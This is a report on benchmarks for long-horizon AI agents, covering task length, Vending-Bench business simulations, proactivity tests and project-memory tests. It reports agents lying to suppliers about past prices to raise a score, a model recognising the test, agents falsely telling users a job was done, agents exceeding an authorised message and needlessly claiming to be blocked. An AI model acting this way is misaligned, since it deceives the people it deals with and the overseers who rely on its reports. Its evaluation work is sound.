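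In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, either by inserting steps that no agent could skip or by joining separate tasks together. As the tasks grew longer, agents built on GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet generally succeeded somewhat less often at first, then failed almost every task beyond a certain length. They reached that point after very few additions to web tasks, and after more additions to operating-system and database tasks.

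Some of the decline on longer tasks comes simply from having more steps at which to fail. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot repair a mistake, it will complete 100 steps about 37% of the time. But with a constant error rate, the success rate falls fastest at the start, so a success rate that stays high and then drops suggests that errors become more frequent as the task grows. The evidence is weaker for web and robot tasks, where the researchers prefer to make long tasks by joining separate ones. An agent that completes each of three unrelated tasks 60% of the time will complete all three only 22% of the time, even if length itself causes it no difficulty.

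The study also sorted failures into seven categories:

- missing a change in the environment
- misreading the instruction
- making a false assumption
- planning badly
- overlooking an earlier instruction
- building on an earlier mistake
- running out of memory

Planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks grew longer. In one example, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments tables, but during a later clean-up step the agent proposes deleting an index on them, although the instruction is still in the text the model receives. Here too, a language model sorted the failures into categories, and it agreed well with a human expert on the 40 runs that the researchers checked. The agents are from 2025, so the task lengths at which they failed are out of date, but the categories can still help a designer decide what to look for.

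### A year of business in a few hours

Simulated businesses avoid the wait by compressing months of decisions and results into hours. The best known is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run simulated and real businesses. *Vending-Bench* puts an agent in charge of one vending machine. The agent starts with $500 in cash and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders goods by email and sets prices. A second AI agent does the physical work, such as stocking the machine and collecting cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula determines what customers buy.

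Each action advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, counting unsold stock at its wholesale price. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took five to ten hours of real time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218 over five runs. The one person who tried the task finished with $844. In Sonnet's worst run, however, it sold nothing. It treated an order as delivered because the expected delivery date had come, and it tried to stock goods that had not arrived. It then declared the business closed, and when the daily fee continued, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. Other models made the same first mistake, which a person could have fixed by checking the inventory later that day. Claude 3.5 Haiku demanded compensation from a supplier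 with one second's notice.

A full memory does not seem to explain these failures. Across nine models, a small sample, the day sales stopped barely correlated with the day the memory filled up. The individual decisions were easy, but the agents could not keep making them sensibly over months. Vending-Bench was therefore a good test of coherence in 2025, but a weaker test of difficult judgement.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a full year and scores only the final bank balance. Suppliers may now overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. Early failures included trusting suppliers too much. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, GPT-5.1 paid one supplier before it had an order specification, and the supplier turned out to be out of business.

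Agents now do much better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra first with an average balance of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. A simulated year cost $810 in computing fees with Astra and $104 with Sol. A dollar balance gives more information than a pass or fail, so researchers need fewer runs to compare agents, but five or six runs per model are still too few to rank models with close results. On the late September leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 was $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, but Andon Labs gave each average a margin of error of more than $1,000.

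Newer models do not always score higher, so an older model's result is not a safe minimum for the next one. Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5's $11,182, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored only $5,422.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's average. There may therefore be room for improvement, but nobody has measured a human result on the new version or shown that a person can reach that figure.

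A model can also raise its balance through conduct that an employer would not want. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. In another, a supplier matched a quote that the model had invented. The money saved by these lies counts toward the score, and Andon Labs found the lies by reading the model's reasoning and emails.

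### What the simulator's author has to decide

A simulated customer can react to price only in ways that somebody has specified. In the original Vending-Bench, GPT-4o assigned each product a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price). The program then adjusted sales for the weather, the day of the week and the season. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned by trial and error that drinks sell better at weekends, but this was a rule the benchmark's designers had written into the simulation.

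A model can also learn the rules in advance. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports a post by Andon Labs about Claude Fable 5.2. The model recognized the test and recalled from the benchmark's paper that every product had an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It ordered too little to get wholesale prices and finished twelfth. Its suspicion was partly correct, since the benchmark's published description lists these difficulties. But its low rank may be weak evidence of how it would run a real shop.

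Real data can make a simulator more faithful. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its simulator on six months of sales records from 99 vending machines. The agent manages 20 machines and a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days. When tested against eight weeks of held-back sales data, the simulator came within 0.7% of the total volume. Its weekly predictions for individual machines were much less accurate, though still better than repeating the average of the previous four weeks.

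The records did not cover every value, so the researchers chose the profit margins, shelf lives, operating costs and customers' responses to price and weather themselves. They say they did not validate these customer responses. Their price elasticities range from 2.4 to 3.5, so a 10% price rise makes a product 20% to 28% less attractive to customers. An agent that sets good prices in AutoVend has therefore adapted to the researchers' assumptions, which may not hold for real customers.

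For comparison, a conventional stock-control program, which works out orders from recent sales and adjusts prices by local trials, finished with about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000, but the other four agents averaged between 92,000 and 148,000. Each agent had only three runs, all in the same simulated world, so the exact ranking could change in another one. Still, a program with fixed rules and no general judgement can do well in AutoVend, so an agent could probably match most of the tested models through careful bookkeeping alone.

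Simulators have an advantage over waiting because every agent faces the same year, and a designer can rerun it with one condition changed to see which decision caused a loss. But the designer decides in advance which kinds of events can happen and which actions are available. The simulator therefore can't test one part of long-horizon judgement, which is working out what might matter before anyone has listed the possibilities. An agent in AutoVend can learn to stock more drinks before a hot weekend, but it will never have to notice that a new café next door is taking its customers, because the simulator doesn't include one.

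## Choosing what to work on without being asked

A shopkeeper who sees a café open next door may start thinking about her drinks sales without being asked. This ability is hard to test in an agent, because in most tests the agent is given its task. An agent asked to find out why February's revenue is too low knows from the start that something is wrong, roughly where, and that somebody thinks it is worth fixing.

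A benchmark can base its tasks on work that people care about and still not test whether an agent can choose what to work on. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 tasks based on duties that workers were keen to delegate, drawn from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted to hand each of their duties to an AI. In one task, the agent compares water-quality records across several years, identifies the communities at high risk and assembles material for a news story. The tasks are difficult, and the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9% on the main set. But every task specifies what the agent must deliver, so the agent doesn't have to decide, for example, that water quality deserves a story.

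### Four levels of initiative

Researchers use the word "proactive" for several abilities, which differ in how much the agent has to choose for itself. Maya's job offers an example of each:

- Asking about a gap in a request: the buyers want last quarter's sales, and the agent asks whether to subtract returned bicycles.
- Inferring an unstated need: the finance director wants February's figure corrected, and the agent also checks March because the new tills are still in use.
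- Spotting an unreported problem: nobody has complained, but the agent notices that the pipeline counts some returns twice.
- Setting priorities among many possible projects: the agent fixes the returns before starting on the faster loading program, and leaves a dozen other improvements for later.

When an agent asks about a gap or infers a need, a person has already chosen the subject. An agent that spots an unreported problem has to find the subject itself, and one that sets priorities must also compare that problem with everything else it could work on. An agent could be very good at asking about unclear requests and still not know what a project needs next.

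### Why nobody can count the missed opportunities

Precision and recall describe how well an agent chooses what to work on. Precision is the share of its unrequested actions that were worth taking, and recall is the share of all worthwhile actions that it took. If an agent raises ten issues in a month and Maya's colleagues find seven of them useful, its precision is 70%. Calculating its recall also requires knowing how many worthwhile issues it missed, and nobody has a list of those. If the agent and Maya had both overlooked the double-counted returns, nobody would have recorded a miss.

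Independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many problems there are. Say one engineer finds ten problems and another finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second engineer found 40% of the first one's problems. If she also found 40% of all the problems, there are about 20 in total. But both engineers will tend to find the obvious problems and miss the obscure ones, so the true total is probably higher.

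Precision and recall are each misleading without the other. An agent can get perfect precision by raising only one obvious issue, or perfect recall by raising everything. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) cites two benchmarks of memory for future tasks whose designers observed the second strategy, an "always remind" failure.

Most designers get a list of the problems an agent should find by planting them. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROBE, a set of 1,000 simulated workplace cases. Each case has about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contain evidence of a single problem, such as an overdue review. The agent must find the evidence, identify the problem and choose the one action out of about 25 that counts as the solution. The best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 40% for the action they chose.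 GPT-5 found 59% of the relevant documents, which the researchers could calculate only because they knew which documents they had planted.

A planted list covers only the problems its author thought of, so an agent that notices a second, genuine problem in a PROBE case gets no credit for it. Every case also contains a problem, so the agent never has to conclude that nothing needs doing. The planted answers are also open to some doubt. Three people with degrees in mathematics or computer science tried shortened cases, with the irrelevant documents removed, and averaged 71% for identifying the problem and 67% for choosing the action. The researchers point out that the three agreed well with one another, which suggests that the task is clearly defined. But they lost a third of the marks for choosing the action even with the search done for them, so some of the "wrong" actions may be reasonable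 alternatives.

### When an interruption pays

Even with a complete list, a designer would have to decide how many false alarms a useful discovery is worth. Suppose a correct intervention saves Maya 60 minutes and a false alarm costs her 5. If p is the probability that the intervention is correct, it saves time on average when

60p − 5(1 − p) > 0, or p > 5/65 ≈ 8%.

More generally, the threshold is C / (B + C), where B is the benefit of a correct intervention and C is the cost of a false alarm. An agent that was right 1 time in 13 would break even, because its twelve false alarms would use up the hour it had saved. Maya would probably have switched it off by then. *PRISM* (2026) states that false alarms erode trust and add to people's mental load, and proposes an agent that speaks only above a threshold set by the relative costs of false alarms and misses.

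Five minutes may also be too low. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture and security work. Losing 15 minutes raises the threshold to 20%, and losing 60 minutes raises it to 50%. Good timing can make a suggestion less disruptive. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) reports a five-day study in which 15 professional developers received 229 unrequested suggestions. The developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came at a natural break, such as just after saving a finished change to the project's history, and dismissed 62% of those that came in the middle of a task.

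The threshold is much higher when a mistake is hard to undo. If Maya would need ten hours to rebuild wrongly deleted sales records, the agent should be at least 91% sure (600/660) before it deletes any. If nobody could rebuild them, the threshold approaches 100%.

Authority also matters, because an unauthorized action can do harm even when it is correct. Suppose the agent corrects the revenue table without the finance director's approval, and the auditors then spend two hours checking what happened. If the correct figure saves only one hour, the agent should not make the change without approval, even if it is certain the change is right.

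Agents can often avoid the dilemma by making a suggestion. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), the computer scientist Horvitz used an email assistant called LookOut to illustrate how software might share initiative with its user. Mutlu, a professor of interaction design, still teaches the paper's weighing of expected benefits against expected drawbacks as the foundation of proactive systems. In a 1999 patent application, Horvitz described a program that estimates how likely a user is to have a certain goal, then does nothing, suggests an action for approval or acts automatically.

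Suppose the agent suspects that the card processor's new file format will break tonight's load. Warning Maya saves her 50 minutes if the agent is right and wastes 5 if it is wrong. Rewriting the loading program saves 60 minutes if the agent is right and wastes 120 if it is wrong. Warning her is better than saying nothing if the agent's chance of being right is above about 9%, but rewriting the program is better than warning her only if that chance is above 92%. Between those probabilities, the agent should warn Maya and not rewrite the program.

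One score can't suit every workplace, because a wrong intervention wastes far more time in some than in others. If an agent is right 60% of the time and each correct intervention saves 60 minutes, 100 interventions save a net 3,400 minutes when each wrong one wastes 5 minutes, but lose a net 20,400 minutes when each wrong one wastes 600.

### How π-Bench scores initiative

*π-Bench* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions, tests how agents handle incomplete requests. Its five simulated users are a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each user has 20 tasks based on the working routines of people in that field. The agent works in the same project folder throughout, and many later tasks depend on earlier ones.

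A task usually begins with a short request. Behind it is a list of hidden intents, which are requirements that the user has not stated. There are 524 of them across the 100 tasks. GPT-5.4 plays the user, reads each of the agent's replies and gives every hidden intent one of three labels:

- completed, if the agent meets the requirement before the user mentions it
- inferred, if the agent asks a specific question about it
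- provided, if the user has to bring it up

The proactivity score is the share that the agent completed or inferred:

proactivity = (completed + inferred) / all hidden intents

A separate completeness score is the share of checklist items that the agent's work satisfies. A passive agent can still score well on it, because by the end of a task the user has supplied everything the agent failed to work out.

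In one task, the researcher asked for a week of meals at 20 to 30 yuan each. He had already mentioned that he was trying to gain muscle and liked tables with a fallback option. DeepSeek V3.2 planned meals within the budget, but the researcher had to supply four of the seven hidden intents: his body measurements, daily nutrient totals, the nutrients in each meal, and substitutes. The model scored 3/7 (43%) for proactivity and 88% for completeness.

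Nine models took the test in spring 2026. GPT-5.4 had the highest average proactivity at 67.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest completeness at 67.6%. Kimi K2.5 scored 61.6% for completeness but only 43.1% for proactivity. The gap was especially large on legal handovers, where the models averaged 84% for completeness and 38% for proactivity. They could draft the documents, but they often left the user to point out missing papers and obstacles. When the researchers removed earlier sessions from related tasks, three models lost an average of 9.5 points of proactivity but only 2.5 points of completeness. The proactivity score therefore partly measures memory of the user.

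The proactivity score measures recall on the designers' list of hidden intents, and π-Bench has no matching measure of precision. A vague question earns nothing, but an agent could ask 30 specific questions and get credit for each that matched a hidden intent, with no deduction for the rest. The tested models did not exploit this, since they resolved only 8% to 12% of the intents by asking. Human experts checked 120 runs and disagreed with 1.5% of GPT-5.4's labels, which is good evidence that it applied the list consistently. However, the experts did not check whether the list contained everything a user might want.

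In one task, an automatic feed sent Claude Opus 4.6 the titles of 49 papers without any instruction. Claude picked out papers on reasoning with images, a subject that interests the same user elsewhere in the benchmark. But the user's hidden intent was for it to list the papers about OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. The user had to ask for them, and Claude scored 40% for proactivity. The designers require that an agent can work out every hidden intent from earlier material or by asking, so Claude may have missed a clue. A real researcher might still have been pleased with its choice, but the score would not reflect that.

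Most of π-Bench tests whether the agent asks about gaps and infers unstated needs. The feed comes closer to letting the agent choose what to work on, but its arrival is still a cue that something may need doing.

### Benchmarks without a request

*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tests agents without assigning them a task. The researchers simulated six months in a company and let an agent read one employee's mail, chats, calendar and files as they stood on a certain date. The agent had to list the work the employee owed and then do it. The researchers planted 120 tasks and added hidden labels to the other records so that a program could count false alarms. The table shows four of the 17 models. The last column is the average score for completed work, with missed tasks scored as zero.

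| Model | Precision | Recall | Completed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.5% | 94.7% | 69.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 60.5% | 94.1% | 63.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 98.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 50.3% | 23.4% |

The strongest models find almost everything on the list, far more than in PROBE a year earlier, though the tests are too different to compare directly. In 60% of the 1,663 false alarms across all runs, the agent reopened a request that someone had already answered, and in 28% it took on a colleague's request. Grok 4.7 reopened 68 finished items per run and still came fourth for completed work, because redundant work does not affect that score. In the remaining false alarms, the agent cited background material, which the program automatically counts as a mistake, so an agent that noticed a genuine problem outside the list would lose precision.

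The AutoBuddy benchmark also tests something easier than spotting an unreported problem. Each planted task has a request somewhere in the workspace, and the agent has to recognize that the request is still open and belongs to this employee. Nobody had written to Maya about the double-counted returns, so a search for open requests would not have found them.

In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) relied on people to judge whether an agent's actions were welcome. They simulated events in the lives of 50 people, such as preparations for a trip, and stopped at various points to see what the agent would do without a request. It could do nothing, draw attention to something, prepare an action or carry one out. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models and accepted 72.9% of those from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of all the rejected responses, 61% came too early or went too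 far.

Good agents often held back. Gemini 3.8 Flash did nothing in 30% of its responses, and the annotators objected to only about a quarter of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often at the same moments, and its acceptance rate was 15 points lower. In one scenario, the user had authorized a message that said only "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request, which the annotator rejected as excessive.

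HALO therefore estimates precision better than the other tests, and its judgements of silence reveal some of the missed needs. But its designers still planted the needs, and only one person judged each response. The annotators also had similar backgrounds, and Pei and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline response may help one user and annoy another.

| Benchmark | Level of initiative | Source of the list | Effect of unwanted action |
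|---|---|---|---|
| π-Bench | Asking about gaps, inferring needs | 524 hidden intents | None |
| PROBE | Spotting a problem | One planted problem per case | A wrong action scores zero |
| AutoBuddy | Close to spotting a problem | 120 planted tasks | Lower precision, same score for completed work |
| HALO | Inferring needs, spotting problems | 400 designed scenarios | An annotator can reject it |

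None of the four tests how well an agent sets priorities. The AutoBuddy agent ranks its tasks by urgency, impact and effort, but it carries out every task that matches the list, so the ranking doesn't affect its score. A designer could allow enough time for only five tasks and see which ones the agent picks. Scoring that choice would require knowing the value of every task, including those left undone. A manager can roughly estimate those values for a pile of overdue reports, but in January nobody could have said how much the double-counted returns would cost by the summer compared with a slow loading program. Choosing the next research step raises the same difficulty, and agents with open-ended goals in the real world face it without a list of tasks.

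### Whether agents lack ability or permission

An agent's low initiative may reflect its training, or what its users permit, more than its ability. ezyang notes that people would be surprised if a coding agent began asking about partner teams and the organization's priorities, although they would expect a newly hired senior engineer to do so. A model may be able to ask such questions but never be instructed to.

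The AutoBuddy results give this objection some support. GPT-6.1 Sol found nearly every task, but it stopped to ask or reported that it was blocked in 41% of the tasks it then attempted. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, did so in 11%. The newer model is unlikely to have lost the ability to send an email, so OpenAI probably made it more inclined to ask, although Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

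Some of those questions may have been sensible. Two requests on the same day often concerned the same customer account, and agents asked which rule to apply. The benchmark treats the requests as separate tasks and counts the question as a failure, but many finance directors would rather answer a question than find a wrong entry in the accounts. Other questions are harder to defend, such as GPT-6.1 Sol's requests for more material in every attempt at three tasks about a list of risks. Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks on the same tasks using the material already available.

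A lack of permission can't explain every failure, however. PROBE tells agents to look for a problem, so reluctance is unlikely to explain why GPT-5 missed relevant documents. In HALO, too much initiative was a more common fault than too little. GPT-5.6 Luna did nothing in only 2.5% of its responses, and the annotators rejected almost half of what it did. It often misjudged when to act or how far to go.

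A designer could separate the two explanations by running the same agent in the same workspace with different permissions. If the agent reports the double-counted returns only when told to mention anything unusual, it had the ability but wasn't using it. If it misses them under every instruction, it probably can't find them. AutoBuddy already partly separates the explanations by scoring finding and completing work separately, because an agent can list a task without changing anything in the company.

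## Remembering a project's history

An agent with full permission to act will still choose its work badly if it doesn't know what the team has already settled. Project memory would have prevented many of the false alarms in AutoBuddy, where agents reopened finished requests. An agent with project memory must recall stated facts and notice when a past decision matters for the present task, but the best-known memory tests measured little beyond recall.

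### The upgrade that Maya turned down

Maya's pipeline uses a free software library to read the files that arrive each night. In week 2 of the quarter, a colleague suggests moving to the library's new version, which is much faster. Maya refuses because the new version can't read the old file format that the warehouse uses for its stock levels. In week 9 the warehouse replaces its stock system, and its files now arrive in a modern format. The message announcing the change doesn't mention the library. In week 12 Maya asks an agent to make the nightly load finish earlier.

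A recall question might be "Why did the team refuse the upgrade?" An agent that answers "because the new version can't read the warehouse's files" gets full marks. A behavioural test gives the agent the week-12 request and checks what it does. The same agent may find the refusal, treat it as a permanent rule, and spend hours on a workaround for the old version. A good colleague would realize that the reason stopped applying in week 9, check that nothing else needs the old version, and suggest the upgrade to Maya.

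An agent can also fail the recall question but pass the behavioural test by luck. It may never have heard of the refusal and upgrade the library just because new versions tend to be faster. A designer can catch this by also making the request in week 7, when the refusal still makes sense. An agent that always upgrades will then break the stock figures, while one that obeys every recorded decision will pass in week 7 and fail in week 12. To pass both times, an agent has to connect the decision with its reason.

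*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between recall and behaviour with 400 invented everyday situations. In one, a user tells an assistant that he cycles to work and months later mentions that he has broken his leg. The researchers ask the assistant directly whether he still cycles to work. Separately, they ask it for a commuting plan for the week, and for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing models they tested.

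| Later remark | Direct question | Ordinary request | Request that assumes the old fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns the same fact | 92% | 71% | 30% |
| Undermines the fact indirectly | 69% | 55% | 14% |

The library upgrade belongs in the second row because the warehouse's message was about something else. The last column also matters at work, since a manager who has forgotten a change will phrase her request as if it never happened.

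Some of the answers STALE treats as correct are debatable. In one case, the user finds a bark scorpion in his boot during a spell of dry heat, and the assistant is expected to conclude that he no longer lives in Portland. But doubtful answers affect all three columns, so they probably don't explain why the model does so much better on direct questions.

### Where an agent keeps its history

A model that starts each session from scratch has no memory of the project, however much text it can read at once. The table shows the main ways to give it memory and what can happen to Maya's refusal in each.

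| Method | How it works | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | The model rereads all earlier messages | Which of two conflicting messages still applies |
| Summaries | A model shortens the history as it grows | The reason for the refusal, if it seemed a minor detail |
| Searchable notes | Software fetches notes that resemble the request | The whole refusal, if the request doesn't mention the library |
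| Repository files | People or agents record decisions beside the code | Whatever nobody wrote down or updated |
| Model weights | Further training changes the model itself | The date and source of the decision, and an easy way to correct it |

Rereading a project's whole history is expensive. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *You don't need long context* that three open models cost 3.6 to 7 times as much per word of output with a context of 256,000 tokens (words or parts of words) as with one of 16,000. They also report that compressing the history frequently reduces leading models' accuracy little or not at all. However, they used self-contained tasks, such as SWE-bench repairs, which don't require remembering a reason somebody gave ten weeks earlier.

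The writer of a summary has to guess what later tasks will need. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents given the complete record of their earlier work on a codebase with agents using one of five memory systems, most of which store condensed notes. The complete record cut the number of steps by about a third, but the memory systems saved hardly any. The researchers think the notes left out useful details of how the earlier work went, such as failed attempts and test results.

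A different weakness of searchable notes is that a note may become relevant only halfway through a task. In *Pulse*, Zhuang, Liang and Ren (2026) describe an agent that knows its user needs wake-up calls but books a hotel without checking that it offers them. They add a second model that watches each step and can stop an action before it takes effect. In Maya's case, a useful time to remind the agent is when it opens the file that lists the library versions.

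Even a successful search can leave the agent with two conflicting notes. Chao and colleagues found that when new information arrived, the memory system LightMem found the related old note in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update. *StaleBench* (2026) describes two systems whose searches returned the same top result for every query. The accuracy of their answers still differed by up to 65.6 percentage points when the notes' dates were hidden, because one system also passed along outdated notes.

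People can read repository files, and the files survive a change of model, but they go out of date. How much harm this does depends on the task. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), an instruction file gave the wrong folder for part of the code. When a bug report was vague, Claude Haiku looked in the wrong folder in all 20 runs and Claude Sonnet in 19 of 20. When the report named the faulty function, Haiku did so in 4 runs and Sonnet in 12. A benchmark with only one kind of bug report could therefore overstate or understate the harm done by the same outdated line.

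### From questions about conversations to work that needs memory

LoCoMo (2024) and LongMemEval (2025) established the usual format for memory benchmarks, in which designers put facts into long conversations and later ask the agent about them. LongMemEval includes facts that change, but Chao and colleagues note that it tests only explicit contradictions. *DolphinBench* (2026) points out another weakness of the format. A question prompts the agent to search its memory and indicates roughly what to look for, while in ordinary work the agent has to "know to remember" without that prompt.

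Several tests go further. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) has 530 queries about facts that people replaced, that expired or that changed back. An agent can't do well on it just by trusting the latest statement, because some facts expire without a replacement. *PACMI* (2026) comes closest to the library upgrade. In each of its 100 cases, one memory supports a second, a decision rests on the second, and new evidence then undermines the chain. The agent must give the current state, avoid being misled by a question that assumes the old one, and still report what used to be true. The last requirement is sensible because Maya may have to explain in week 12 why the pipeline ran on old software for so long.

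These are short, invented histories. *MemU-Bench* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses longer ones, made by having people act out daily phone use on a simulated device. Its 29 histories run from about 100 to 800 steps, cover more than 30 apps and include accidental taps and interruptions. The agent turns a history into notes and then receives one of 118 vague requests, such as calling the repairman a friend recommended. It has to find the number in its notes or on the phone and place the call. Programs check the phone's databases for the result, and a model judges any free text.

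The table shows success rates with no history, with a running summary, and with AppMem, a scaffold from the same researchers that files notes by app and tracks unfinished activities.

| Model | No history | Summary | AppMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.7% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.4% | 40.7% | 64.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.8% | 52.5% | 55.1% |

Claude scores higher than Gemini with summaries but lower with AppMem. Each figure comes from one run of 118 tasks, so a gap of about ten points between two models could be chance. But Gemini gained nearly 24 points from the change of scaffold and Claude gained less than 3, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. A memory score therefore reflects the model and scaffold together and may not hold when either changes. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues list measuring how much each contributes among the field's main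 unsolved measurement problems.

MemU-Bench requires an agent to act on its history, but the agent mostly has to remember simple details, such as a phone number or the name of a song. The agent doesn't have to judge whether the reason for an old decision still applies. The histories also cover hours or days of staged activity, whereas a project runs for months.

MemDev-Bench takes 555 tasks from two versions of SWE-bench and links them to 4,869 earlier changes in the same real codebases, some of them several years older. The agent first works through a selection of the earlier changes in date order and stores what it learns, then attempts the main task. Although the history is real, the agent replays it in separate exercises, so its choices in one task never become part of the code it faces in the next, and no colleague changes a plan along the way. None of these benchmarks follows a single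 live project for months. *PROJECTMEM* (2026), which describes a decision log where a new decision can replace an old one, reports six months of live use across 27 projects, but the developers studied their own work and had no common tasks on which others could compare agents.

### How an agent can pass or fail for other reasons

Planted facts are easier to find than the knowledge a project depends on. Many software teams keep architecture decision records, short files that explain a choice and its consequences. In *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026) looked for earlier decisions that later ones depend on. In a British government publishing program, for instance, the decision to store every revision of a document in the program's own database assumes an earlier decision to have that database, but the later record never refers to the earlier one. Of 58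 dependencies between decisions, 16 were unwritten like this one. Matching words between records found about half of the written dependencies but only 2 of the 16 unwritten ones.

Current models can do much better. Qwen3.8-27B found 15 of the 16 on average when it reasoned before answering, although about four in ten of its suggestions were wrong. Its task was also easier than that of Maya's agent, because the researchers gave it a list of at most 40 earlier decisions to choose from. Two language models supplied the correct answers, so the test may favour dependencies that models notice. A test built from records also can't include knowledge that nobody recorded, such as a shop manager's habit of entering returns on Mondays.

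An agent tested on a public project may already have the answer. Chen and colleagues found that their agent, without any memory, solved 93% of the SWE-bench tasks when it could search the web, where the original repairs are published, and 73% when they blocked those sources. Blocking those sources doesn't remove anything the model learned in training. The agent has the same training with and without memory, so this doesn't make memory look better than it is, but memory can't improve the result on a task the agent can already solve.

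An agent may also work out an answer afresh, which is useful but isn't memory. When Liu and colleagues checked one agent's results by hand, they found it had completed 35.6% of the phone tasks. In nearly a third of those successes, its notes lacked the necessary information, and it had found what it needed by looking around the phone.

Designers can rule out rediscovery by making the answer impossible to infer. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a small codebase with two interchangeable login modules. The team had approved one of them, and only a note from an earlier session recorded which. In five runs each, two models always chose the wrong module without the note and never chose it with the note. The agents without the note called the choice a tie and guessed, but random guesses would have been right about half the time. They must have shared a preference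 for the unapproved module, perhaps because it came first. If the team had approved that module instead, the test would have shown no benefit from memory, so designers should repeat the test with the other module approved.

Finally, an agent may remember correctly and still fail because the work is too hard. In *Take It From Here* (2026), coding agents take over an existing project whose requirements have changed. Giving them the correct requirements raised the share that left existing features intact from 51% to 91%. The share that passed the tests for the requested change rose only from 6.3% to 9.0%, so better memory alone would have fixed few of the failures on those tests.

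### One task with a true, a missing or an outdated history

A cleaner experiment gives the same agent the same task under three conditions. In the first, the agent gets the true history, which for the week-12 request includes the refusal, the reason for it and the warehouse's new format. In the second, it gets an outdated history that stops in week 8. In the third, it gets no history. The current warehouse files must be available in all three conditions, so that an agent with the outdated history has a fair chance to discover that the reason for the refusal no longer applies.

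*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on changes to software tools. The researchers built a calendar, a task list and a mail program, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, priority 1 is the highest in one version of the task list, and priority 4 is the highest in the other. Before the test task, an agent did a similar task on the same version, on the other version, or not at all. The researchers tested every change in both directions, so the same default guess couldn't be right both times. The table shows the average for six models when the manual gave a value's range but not its meaning.

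| Comparison | What the difference measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True history minus none | Benefit of valid memory | 100% − 63% = 37 points |
| None minus outdated history | Harm from relying on old memory | 63% − 23% = 40 points |
| True minus outdated history | Total cost when the history goes out of date | 100% − 23% = 77 points |

A person might well make the same mistake, since the manual didn't settle the matter, although the agents could have checked what the program had stored. Failures are harder to excuse when the tool's description showed the change. For example, after the calendar renamed "attendees" to "guests", agents with old experience often still wrote "attendees", even though the description listed the new name. Across all such changes, they succeeded only 49% of the time. In nearly all the failed runs, the agent ended by telling the user that the job was done. Agents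 with any earlier experience, valid or not, consulted the manual first in at most 6% of runs.

An average can hide this kind of harm. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) compares runs of the same tasks with and without memory. On 120 tasks in which a program checks formal proofs, its method turned 17 failures into passes and 11 passes into failures, for a net gain of 6. Some tasks would change from pass to fail between two runs even without memory, so these counts partly reflect chance. To address this, Chen and colleagues read the failures on tasks that their agent had solved three times without memory. They found 115 runs in which a remembered solution had visibly shaped the mistake, most often because the agent applied it to the wrong part of the code.

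Xu and colleagues also found that it matters who writes an agent's history. Researchers often write it themselves. When such a history included one step where the agent checked its result, most of the harm disappeared, because the agents copied the check. A tidy, invented history can therefore make an agent look more careful than it would be with its own.

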